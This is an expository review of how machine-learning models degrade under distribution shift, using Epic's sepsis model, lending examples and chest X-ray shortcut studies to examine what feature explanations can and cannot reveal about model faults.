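The earlier model erred on 5% of salaried and 20% of self-employed applicants. If its inputs include employment status and the salaried share falls from 90% to 50%, each salaried case gets a weight of 5/9 and each self-employed case a weight of 5. The estimated error rate is 0.9 × 5/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 12.5%, which is the correct new rate and requires no new outcomes to calculate.

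Under label shift the calculation starts from the model's outputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the fact that if P(X|Y) hasn't changed, the model flags the same share of true cases as before, and the same share of the others. Suppose the clinic flags every patient with a fever as a flu case. It flags 80% of flu patients and 20% of the rest, so if q is the new rate of flu,

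share flagged = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

When the share flagged reaches 38%, q must be 30%. The method fails if the model flags both groups at the same rate, because then the share flagged doesn't depend on q.

The two assumptions can give different answers for the same data. The clinic observes only that the share of patients with a fever has risen from 26% to 38%. If the cause is a flu outbreak, this is label shift, and the rule is still wrong for 20% of patients. If instead a neighbouring clinic that used to see feverish patients has closed, and the chance that a fever means flu is still 31%, this is covariate shift, and the rule is wrong for 28%. Garg and colleagues give a more general example of the same conflict. The clinic needs to know something about the cause before it can tell which error rate applies.

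The lender could instead assume that the model stays calibrated on the new cases, and calculate its expected error rate from its own probabilities. But Solozobov observes that concept shift destroys calibration, so the estimate is least reliable when the lender most needs it. Garg and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require calibration. If a model errs on 10% of old test cases, they find the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall, and use the share of new cases below that level as the estimated error rate. On standard image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It would still give the same estimate for both of the lender's two futures.

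Prediction sets have the same limitation. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that guaranteeing sets that are both short and reliable for every outcome class requires new outcomes or an assumption that limits how P(Y|X) can change.

A random sample of new outcomes avoids these assumptions. By Hoeffding's inequality, following up 400 randomly chosen cases gives the error rate for that period to within 6.8 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The sample has to include people the lender would normally refuse, and the lender has to wait for the outcomes before it can calculate the error rate.

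### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The best-known deployed case is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, sells the model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many.

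*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Finlayson and colleagues, gives two explanations for the false alerts. The first is that patients' demographic characteristics changed, which would be covariate shift if the relationship between inputs and sepsis had stayed the same. The second is that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift. Both may well have happened, since a new virus brought in different patients and gave many of them a fever without a bacterial infection.

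Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis model alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and sent healthier patients home. But that alone would have left the number of alerts about the same. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

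These counts confirm what the nurses reported, but they don't show that the model became less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have concerned people who were dangerously ill. The case is therefore weaker evidence of lost accuracy than its fame suggests. The hospital still had good reason to switch the alerts off, because even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, and a routine designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with a virus.

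The model had also performed badly before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 and 2019. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 50%. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations. Epic had reported much better results, but it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The gap between the two sets of results therefore doesn't measure how much the model had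 aged.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many or far too few alerts.

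The comparison doesn't show how out of date the first version was, because the second uses a different algorithm and benefits from local tuning. It would probably have done better even if medical practice hadn't changed since 2015. The recorded outcomes may also be biased, because the study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction correct, which is the opposite of the bias that arises when treatment prevents the predicted event. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

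How a model is evaluated can affect its measured performance more than which version is used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version in 31,951 hospitalizations. Taking each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis gave an AUC of 0.86, while counting every prediction separately gave 0.62. A hospital that changed its evaluation method between two checks could therefore see the AUC fall or rise sharply even if the model's performance had not changed.

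By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues cite. More than 100 organisations still used the first version, whose fixed coefficients came from records about ten years old.

### How fast models age

In 2022 a study tried to measure ageing across many models at once. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four types of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They simulated thousands of deployments. For each one they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model again some days, months or years later. They measured ageing by the ratio

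relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training

Vela and colleagues report that models got worse over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested. Sometimes the error grew slowly, and sometimes it stayed low for a year and then rose sharply. In some cases the typical error hardly changed, but the worst errors grew.

The 91% is a percentage of simulated combinations of model and dataset, and none of the models was in use. Vela and colleagues give no threshold for what counts as degraded, so we can't tell how many models became too poor to use. The combinations also overlap a good deal, since 15 of the datasets cover airports and 11 cover stocks. The test was lenient in one respect, because they left out any dataset with an abrupt change in the quantity to be predicted.

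Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is distinct from drift in the data, which can trigger it but can't fully explain it. Their best evidence is that a linear model stayed accurate for years on the same weather data where a neural network broke down after one year. This shows that a change in the data can make one model inaccurate without affecting another. But a fixed model's expected error can't change unless the joint distribution of inputs and target does, so some shift must have occurred, even if it was too gradual to see in a graph of the target. Their results suggest that the seasons are one source. Errors on flight delays and waiting times rose and fell over the year although the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern, and a weather model trained on three months of data had a stronger yearly cycle of errors than one trained on twelve months.

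*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares an intensive care sepsis model's performance on patients from 2008 to 2010, the period of its training data, with its performance on patients from 2017 to 2019. The model did worse on the later patients but was still useful. Among 100 of them, 11 of whom had sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its original performance.

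A newer study detected no drift in performance over a shorter period. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version of Epic's model on local records from the first five months of 2023 and ran it at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024. They kept the model unchanged, hid its scores from clinicians so that its alerts could not affect treatment, and calculated its performance for each week, over 198,494 encounters in all. The newest training records were about nine and a half months old when the test began and fifteen months old when it ended, which suggests that yearly retraining might have been enough in that setting. But the study covered less than half a year, too short to reveal a seasonal cycle like those in the simulations, and it did not coincide with a new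 epidemic like COVID-19, which had tested the model's predecessor.

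## What an explanation can and cannot show about a fault

A lender that waits for borrowers to default learns late that its model is outdated, but it can compute an explanation on the day of each decision. Much of the interest in explanations comes from the hope that a reader will notice a bad prediction in time.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of a public agency that uses a model to pick homes for lead inspections. If 5% of all households have lead hazards and 30% of the homes the model picks do, 300 inspections would find 90 hazards, compared with 15 for random visits, but inspectors would still visit 210 homes without one. Explanations, combined with the inspectors' own expertise, could help them "determine when the model is wrong" and skip some of those homes. *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge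 AI and Humans* (Lai, Carton and Tan, 2020) describes the same hope for people working with models, who can supposedly recognise when a prediction is "unfair, nonsensical, or otherwise unreliable" by scrutinising the logic behind it. Both papers note that user studies had not yet confirmed this.

The argument has five premises:

1. Some of the model's outputs are wrong and don't look wrong.
2. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the output rested on.
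3. The fault shows in what the output rested on.
4. Someone who reads the explanation has independent knowledge by which to recognise the fault.
5. That person then acts rightly.

Explanations help people catch a fault only if all five conditions hold for it. Few people dispute the first, since predictions alone reveal some faults but not others. A predicted default risk of −7% looks wrong without any explanation, but a prediction of 15% for someone whose true risk is 10% does not. Experiments are needed to find out whether people act correctly. The other three conditions depend on the kind of fault, and one can test them largely by working through examples.

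In some cases, an explanation can reveal a fault to someone who knows how the data were recorded. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a model that ranks police officers by their risk of misconduct, such as unjustified use of force. A department decides whether an incident was unjustified long after it happened, so a developer who trains the model on complete incident records may include the verdict by accident. A ranking of inputs by importance would put the status of the case near the top. Anyone who knows when the department fills in that field would realise that it won't be available when the model makes real predictions.

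### Chance errors

Two applicants each have average debt and two missed payments. The model gives both a 15% risk, but only one repays. Both have attributions of 0 for debt and +5 for missed payments, because attributions are calculated from the model, the applicant's inputs and the reference data, which are the same for both. Their counterfactual explanations are the same for this reason too.

Some methods give different explanations for identical inputs. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that many methods that treat the model as a black box generate random data, so the results can vary between two runs on the same case. That difference comes from the random numbers and has nothing to do with who will repay.

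An officer who refuses some of these files because they look suspicious is in effect choosing at random, which increases the expected number of mistakes.

Many of the wasted lead inspections may be chance errors too. If the model accurately gives each home on its list a 30% risk, about 210 of 300 visits will be wasted. An inspector can still do better if he has information the model lacks, such as that the landlord has just stripped the old paint. To avoid counting this twice, he can check that renovations aren't among the model's inputs. The list of inputs is the same for every home, so the explanation of one home's score adds little to this check.

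A calibrated probability can't separate the two applicants either, but the officer can use it to estimate how often she will be wrong if she approves people like them, which she can't do with the attributions alone. An applicant with a debt ratio of 42.5 and one missed payment also has a risk of 15%, but with +5 from debt and 0 from missed payments. Approving this applicant is as risky as approving either of the other two, despite the different explanation. Someone with a debt ratio of 80 also has +5 from missed payments, but a risk of 35%. Adding the attributions to the average prediction only gives the officer the probability again. If she has time to investigate only a few approvals, she should start with those that have the highest predicted risk, whatever their explanations.

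### Concept shift

Now suppose that missed payments stop predicting default. The lender has begun to collect instalments automatically on payday, so forgetful borrowers no longer default more often than others. Meanwhile unemployment has risen, and the overall default rate is still 10%. The same mix of people apply as before. Among 1,000 applicants with average debt, the figures might be these:

| Missed payments | Applicants | Predicted risk | Share from missed payments | Expected defaults before | Expected defaults now |
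|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 5% | −5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 500 | 10% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 250 | 15% | +5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 0 on average | 100 | 100 |

The model still estimates the risk of the applicant with two missed payments at 15%, including 5 points for the missed payments, although her true risk is now 10%. Her explanation hasn't changed because nothing used to calculate it has changed. It is still faithful, since the model did add 5 points for her missed payments.

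Looking at more explanations doesn't help. The model and the mix of applicants haven't changed, so the distribution of explanations hasn't either. Any average, ranking or statistical test that uses only these explanations will give the same result as before, apart from random variation in who applies. This refutes the claim that explanations of a fixed model will always reveal that it is outdated. The argument applies to any explanation calculated without new outcomes, whether or not the model is linear or the explanation uses Shapley values.

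The example is a special case of Garg and colleagues' result that, in general, nobody can work out a model's new accuracy from unlabelled cases. Researchers who monitor explanations accept this limit. Mougan and colleagues write that their method "is not able to detect concept shifts", and give buying behaviour before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

In this example, the lender can't detect the fault even from the outcomes if it looks only at the total, because it expected 100 defaults and got 100. It has to compare predictions with outcomes for each group. Among the 250 applicants with no missed payments, it expected 12 or 13 defaults and got 25, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

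Once outcomes are known, explanations can help describe what changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis on the same monitoring method, simulates this with 50,000 cases and two inputs. At first the outcome is X₁² × X₂ plus noise, and later it is X₁ × X₂² plus noise. The distributions of the inputs and of the outcomes are the same in both periods. One model is trained on each period, and a statistical test finds a difference between the two models' Shapley values but not between their predictions. Because the second model has learned from the new outcomes, the simulation doesn't show that the first model's explanations would have revealed the change. If the lender retrained its model on the new defaults, the share from two missed payments would fall from +5 to 0, and comparing the old and new explanations would show which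 relation had changed.

### What the reader has to know

Before the outcomes arrive, only a reader who knows that missed payments no longer matter can object to the 5 points the model adds for them. A loan officer who has heard about the automatic collection might reason that forgetfulness is no longer a risk and ignore those points. The explanation helps her by showing that the model still counts missed payments and by how much, but she has to learn about the change from another source.

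Her knowledge may also be incomplete. Suppose she corrects the predicted default rate from 15% to 10% for applicants with two missed payments but leaves the other predictions unchanged, because she sees nothing wrong with giving people credit for a clean record. The lender then expects 87.5 defaults among the 1,000 applicants, but 100 of them default. Her correction makes the total forecast worse, even though it is right for each applicant she applies it to.

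Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model imitates a skill people already have from tasks in which it discovers patterns people don't know. They suggest that people may lack the intuitions needed to use simple explanations in discovery tasks. Predicting loan default is mostly a discovery task, since a loan officer can't tell from a form whether somebody will repay in two years' time. Even a model that imitates a human skill may pick up patterns that don't match human intuition. So an explanation that surprises an expert may mean that the model is wrong, or that it has found something she didn't know. She needs evidence about the input itself to tell which, and when she has that evidence, she could often have judged the case without the model.

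Users' knowledge of the model can also go out of date. Developers retrain models to keep up with changes in the data, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the resulting changes in a model's behaviour can disrupt users' understanding of it and greatly reduce how well people and model perform together. If the lender retrains its model and the officer keeps subtracting 5 points for two missed payments, she turns a correct 10% into 5%. A new explanation would help here by showing that missed payments now contribute nothing.

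### Explanations that mislead or contradict each other

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega warn in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that a developer who uses an unfaithful explanation to investigate an error may miss its source and correct the wrong thing. Bove and colleagues note that methods that search for an explanation by optimisation can fail to find one that meets their own requirements. Someone reading the result may not be able to tell that this has happened.

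Perhaps more often, explanations of the same prediction conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 had often met such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another, and would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not given the second. This data scientist was using explanations as hoped, applying knowledge about bankruptcy to judge a prediction, but the judgement depended on which software produced the explanation.

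Two methods can conflict in this way even when neither is wrong. For example, the lending model gives an applicant with a debt ratio of 20 and two missed payments a risk of 10 − 4 + 5 = 11%. Her Shapley value for debt is −4, because her debts are below average. Another common method multiplies each input by its gradient, the change in the prediction per unit of the input. This gives debt 0.4 × 20 = +8, because her risk is 8 points higher than it would be if she had no debts. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "debt: −4" or "debt: +8" can't tell whether the software compared her debts with the average or with zero.

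Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several models. Their data included 1,000 German loan applicants and 4,937 American defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of 7. However, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Gradients multiplied by inputs also agreed well with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's response as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. Methods from the first pair disagreed strongly with methods from the second. A possible reason is that plain gradients can ignore differences between applicants, as in the lending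 model, where they are 0.4 and 5 for everyone. Missed payments therefore always rank first, while methods that also use the applicant's own values can rank debt first.

In 86% of responses about resolving such conflicts, practitioners surveyed by the same researchers either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, in about two-thirds of the conflicts that included it, but familiarity with a method is a poor reason to believe its explanation.

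Even within one method, such as Shapley values, the meaning of "what the output rested on" can be unclear. Suppose a model uses only debt and ignores the applicant's district. An applicant has a debt ratio of 50, while the average is 40 in her district and 30 overall. If the software fills in unknown inputs based on how they relate to the known ones in the data, knowing only her district raises the expected prediction from 10% to 14%, and knowing only her debt raises it from 10% to 18%. The Shapley values are then +6 percentage points for debt and +2 for district. A reader who objects to the use of districts would raise a false alarm about an input the model never reads. If the software instead fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, district gets 0, which is more useful for finding faults in the model.

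One might hope to settle such conflicts by testing each explanation for faithfulness, but accepted tests can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, which must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. Suppose a lender can name only one reason, and its model gives an applicant with a bankruptcy, heavy debts and a recent job loss a 90% risk of default. When one replaces some of these facts with average values, the model gives the following risks:

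| Facts kept | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy only | 40% |
| Heavy debts only | 20% |
| Bankruptcy and job loss | 45% |
| Heavy debts and job loss | 80% |

The sufficiency test keeps only the stated reason and measures how far the model's score falls, with a smaller fall indicating a more faithful reason. In an invented example, the score falls by 50 points when only the bankruptcy is kept and by 70 when only the debts are kept, so this test ranks bankruptcy as more faithful. The comprehensiveness test removes only the stated reason, and a larger fall indicates a more faithful one. Removing the bankruptcy lowers the score by 10 points and removing the debts lowers it by 45, so this test ranks debt as more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank reasons in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third test, which checks how well attributions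 predict the effect of changing the inputs.

They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone states what the explanation claims about the model, and that the setting can justify some of the choices this leaves open. For finding faults, the most relevant claim is usually that the prediction would change if one corrected or removed the suspect input. This favours comprehensiveness over sufficiency. An explanation that suits a refusal letter may therefore be the wrong one for an engineer.

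Tests that alter the suspected cause don't always support the attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model, with the effects of changing those features. SHAP's scores for how much each feature mattered had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects. The study detected no reliable agreement on the direction of the effects. Because these features are internal to a network, the result is weak evidence about a loan model with named inputs, where one can often directly calculate the effect of changing an input.

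### Which faults show

Explanations are more useful for finding a wrong input value than for finding most other faults. Suppose a clerk enters a debt ratio of 50 for the applicant whose ratio is 20. The model estimates her risk at 23% instead of 11%, and the lender rejects her because its limit is 15%. An explanation that lists +8 for debt directs her to the figure that raised her estimated risk, and she has the documents to prove it wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues include this kind of appeal among the main uses of explanations. A copy of her application form would also reveal the mistake, but the explanation shows that it is worth disputing.

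A pipeline fault can be harder to see in one applicant's explanation. When every debt ratio reaches the model as 30, each explanation gives debt a share of 0, which is ordinary for one applicant but suspicious for hundreds in a row. Under covariate shift, more applicants are heavily in debt, so large shares for debt become more common, but each explanation can still be correct. This change doesn't show whether the model predicts badly for these applicants.

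Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that attributions alone won't be enough for judging individual predictions. They suggest that users may also need to know how a case compares with the training data and how the model behaves on similar cases. What a user needs depends on the fault:

| Fault | What an explanation shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error: one of two identical applicants defaults | The same shares for both | A calibrated probability, or a new input that separates them |
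| Wrong input value: a debt ratio of 20 entered as 50 | +8 for debt instead of −4 | Someone who knows the true value |
| Pipeline fault: every debt ratio set to 30 | 0 for debt in every file | A comparison across many files, and someone who can trace the data feed |
| Covariate shift: more applicants with heavy debts | Large shares for debt more often, but no error rate | Known error rates for each type of applicant, or new outcomes |
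| Concept shift: missed payments stop predicting default | The same shares as before | New outcomes compared group by group, or outside knowledge of the change |
| Spurious feature: an input that predicts the outcome only in the training data | A share for that input, if the explanation is faithful and the input has a recognisable name | Knowledge of why the input predicted the outcome, and a test on data where that reason doesn't hold |

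## Models that are accurate in tests for the wrong reasons

A model can depend on a coincidence in its training data and still do well in tests, because the held-out cases usually contain the same coincidence. Suppose the lender's old loans come from two towns. In one, applicants filled in paper forms, and 20% of them defaulted after a factory closed. In the other, everyone applied online and 5% defaulted. A model fitted to these loans can predict default from the type of form and do equally well on held-out loans from the same towns. But when the lender introduces online forms in the factory town, the model will rate applicants there as safe. The type of form is a spurious feature, an input that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that does not hold when the model is used.

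### Equal scores from different inputs

In these records the form and the town always go together, so the data can't settle which of them a model should use. Let town be 1 for the factory town and 0 for the other, and let paper be 1 for a paper form and 0 for an online one. Take any formula of the type

predicted default risk (%) = 5 + a × town + b × paper, where a + b = 15

All such formulas give 20% to everyone in the training file who lives in the factory town and 5% to everyone else in it, so they have the same loss on the file and the same score on any test set drawn from it. If the computer starts its search from random values of a and b, it can end with a different pair each time. The formulas' predictions differ only for kinds of people the file doesn't contain. For a factory-town resident who applies online, the prediction is 5 + a, which is 20% if a is 15 and 5% if a is 0.

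*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term underspecification for this problem, in which one training procedure can return many models that score equally well in tests but behave differently in use. The inputs don't have to coincide exactly for this to happen. If form and town disagree in only 20 of 10,000 test cases, relying on the wrong one changes the measured error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

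An explanation can show which inputs these models use, which the test score can't. Suppose a fifth of applicants live in the factory town, so the average prediction is 8%. An applicant from that town gets 20%, 12 points above the average. If the software fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, her Shapley values assign all 12 points to the town when a is 15, and all 12 to the form when b is 15. A loan officer who knows about the factory would object to the model that uses the form. But if the software relies on how the inputs are related in the data, the town and the form get 6 points each under all of these formulas, and the officer can't tell the models apart.

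### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s health-care project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

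In the data, patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients will be accurate when tested on the hospitals' records, since the test patients also received intensive care. If doctors then use its predictions to decide who stays in hospital, and send asthma patients home, 25% of those patients will die.

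The rule was easy to question because it explicitly linked asthma to lower risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule looked wrong to them. The way hospitals treated patients with asthma explained why the rule was still accurate, and why it would fail if used to decide whom to admit.

The project's researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by removing that input, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could change that weight by hand. They inferred the networks' fault from the rules, which came from the same data, and never demonstrated it in the networks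 themselves.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.86%. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a term for each of ten pairs of inputs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can look at each of the 56 curves and heat maps. On 4,352 held-out patients, the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so making it readable did not reduce accuracy here.

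Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, and wanted this investigated before anyone removed the terms from the model. The heart rate curve revealed an oddity in the data. The file gave a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients and contained no values between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had coded every normal rate as 0.

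The rule-based program of the 1990s had not produced any rules about chest pain or heart disease. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk, Caruana said he believed the old neural networks had learned those patterns too, without anybody noticing. If so, reading the program's rules had revealed only some of the neural networks' faults.

An expert can repair the newer model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it. But if almost all asthma patients received intensive care, the expert can't tell from the records how high to redraw it. The repair should make the test score slightly worse, because the asthma patients in the test data received that care too. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who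 want to know what will happen under the usual treatment, but not for decisions about that treatment.

### Marks on chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks used (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

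Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19-positive images, collected from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the US National Institutes of Health. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models lost as much performance as the original networks. The original networks' performance fell just as much when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the drop is unlikely to be due to different definitions of the disease.

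The researchers then computed saliency maps, which are feature attributions that give each pixel of an image a share of the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely check for COVID-19. The style of the letters differed visibly between the image collections.

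A highlighted region may still have little effect on the prediction, so DeGrave and colleagues tested how much changing parts of an image altered the model's output. In one test, they swapped the letters on a COVID-positive X-ray with those on a negative one. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these patches had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four had a larger effect on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the predicted odds.

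Labelled images from other hospitals revealed that the networks were unreliable, and the maps helped to identify the cause only afterwards. DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless argue that testing at another hospital is not enough. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex can use it as a shortcut at both, and its score won't drop. They conclude that developers should have to explain such models before hospitals use them. This is a good argument for looking beyond test scores, but saliency maps may not reveal this kind of shortcut. Sex affects the whole chest, so a map that highlights the chest doesn't show whether the network is using signs of disease or signs of sex.

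### Planting a fault on purpose

Cases where an explanation revealed a fault don't show how often explanations miss one, because nobody reports the faults that stay hidden. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore created faults themselves. They pasted pictures of birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could also tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

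One study computed maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a reference map that gave all the weight to the background. Its similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a looser reference, based on the network's own response to an empty background, every method scored at least 0.78. Most of the maps therefore showed the planted fault.

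The maps were much less useful for detecting wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map for the same image from a network trained with the correct label.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With maps from three explanation methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the second model highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

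Anyone can see a bamboo forest in a picture. In real use, people may not know what to look for, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees as well as pictures of dogs. To check that a model had learned the planted signal, they measured

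spurious score = P( model predicts class j with the signal added, given that it predicts another class without it )

where j is the class that had the signal in training. They counted a model as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all the signals were below 0.1.

When the images contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. For the blur, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps would have been little help even to someone who suspected a blurred background.

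The maps also gave false alarms. In the dog pictures, one common method's map matched the "only the tag" reference slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71), so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. The researchers compared the maps that normal and tag-reliant models produced for such images. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem, although by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate only weak similarity. The maps did differ, but an engineer given a single model has no normal version to compare it with.

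*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a more optimistic reply. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. Even if explanations contain information about these correlations, the engineer still needs a way to recognise it without a normal model.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either a saliency map, a score for how much each human-chosen concept mattered, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or only the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

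| Shown with the prediction | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

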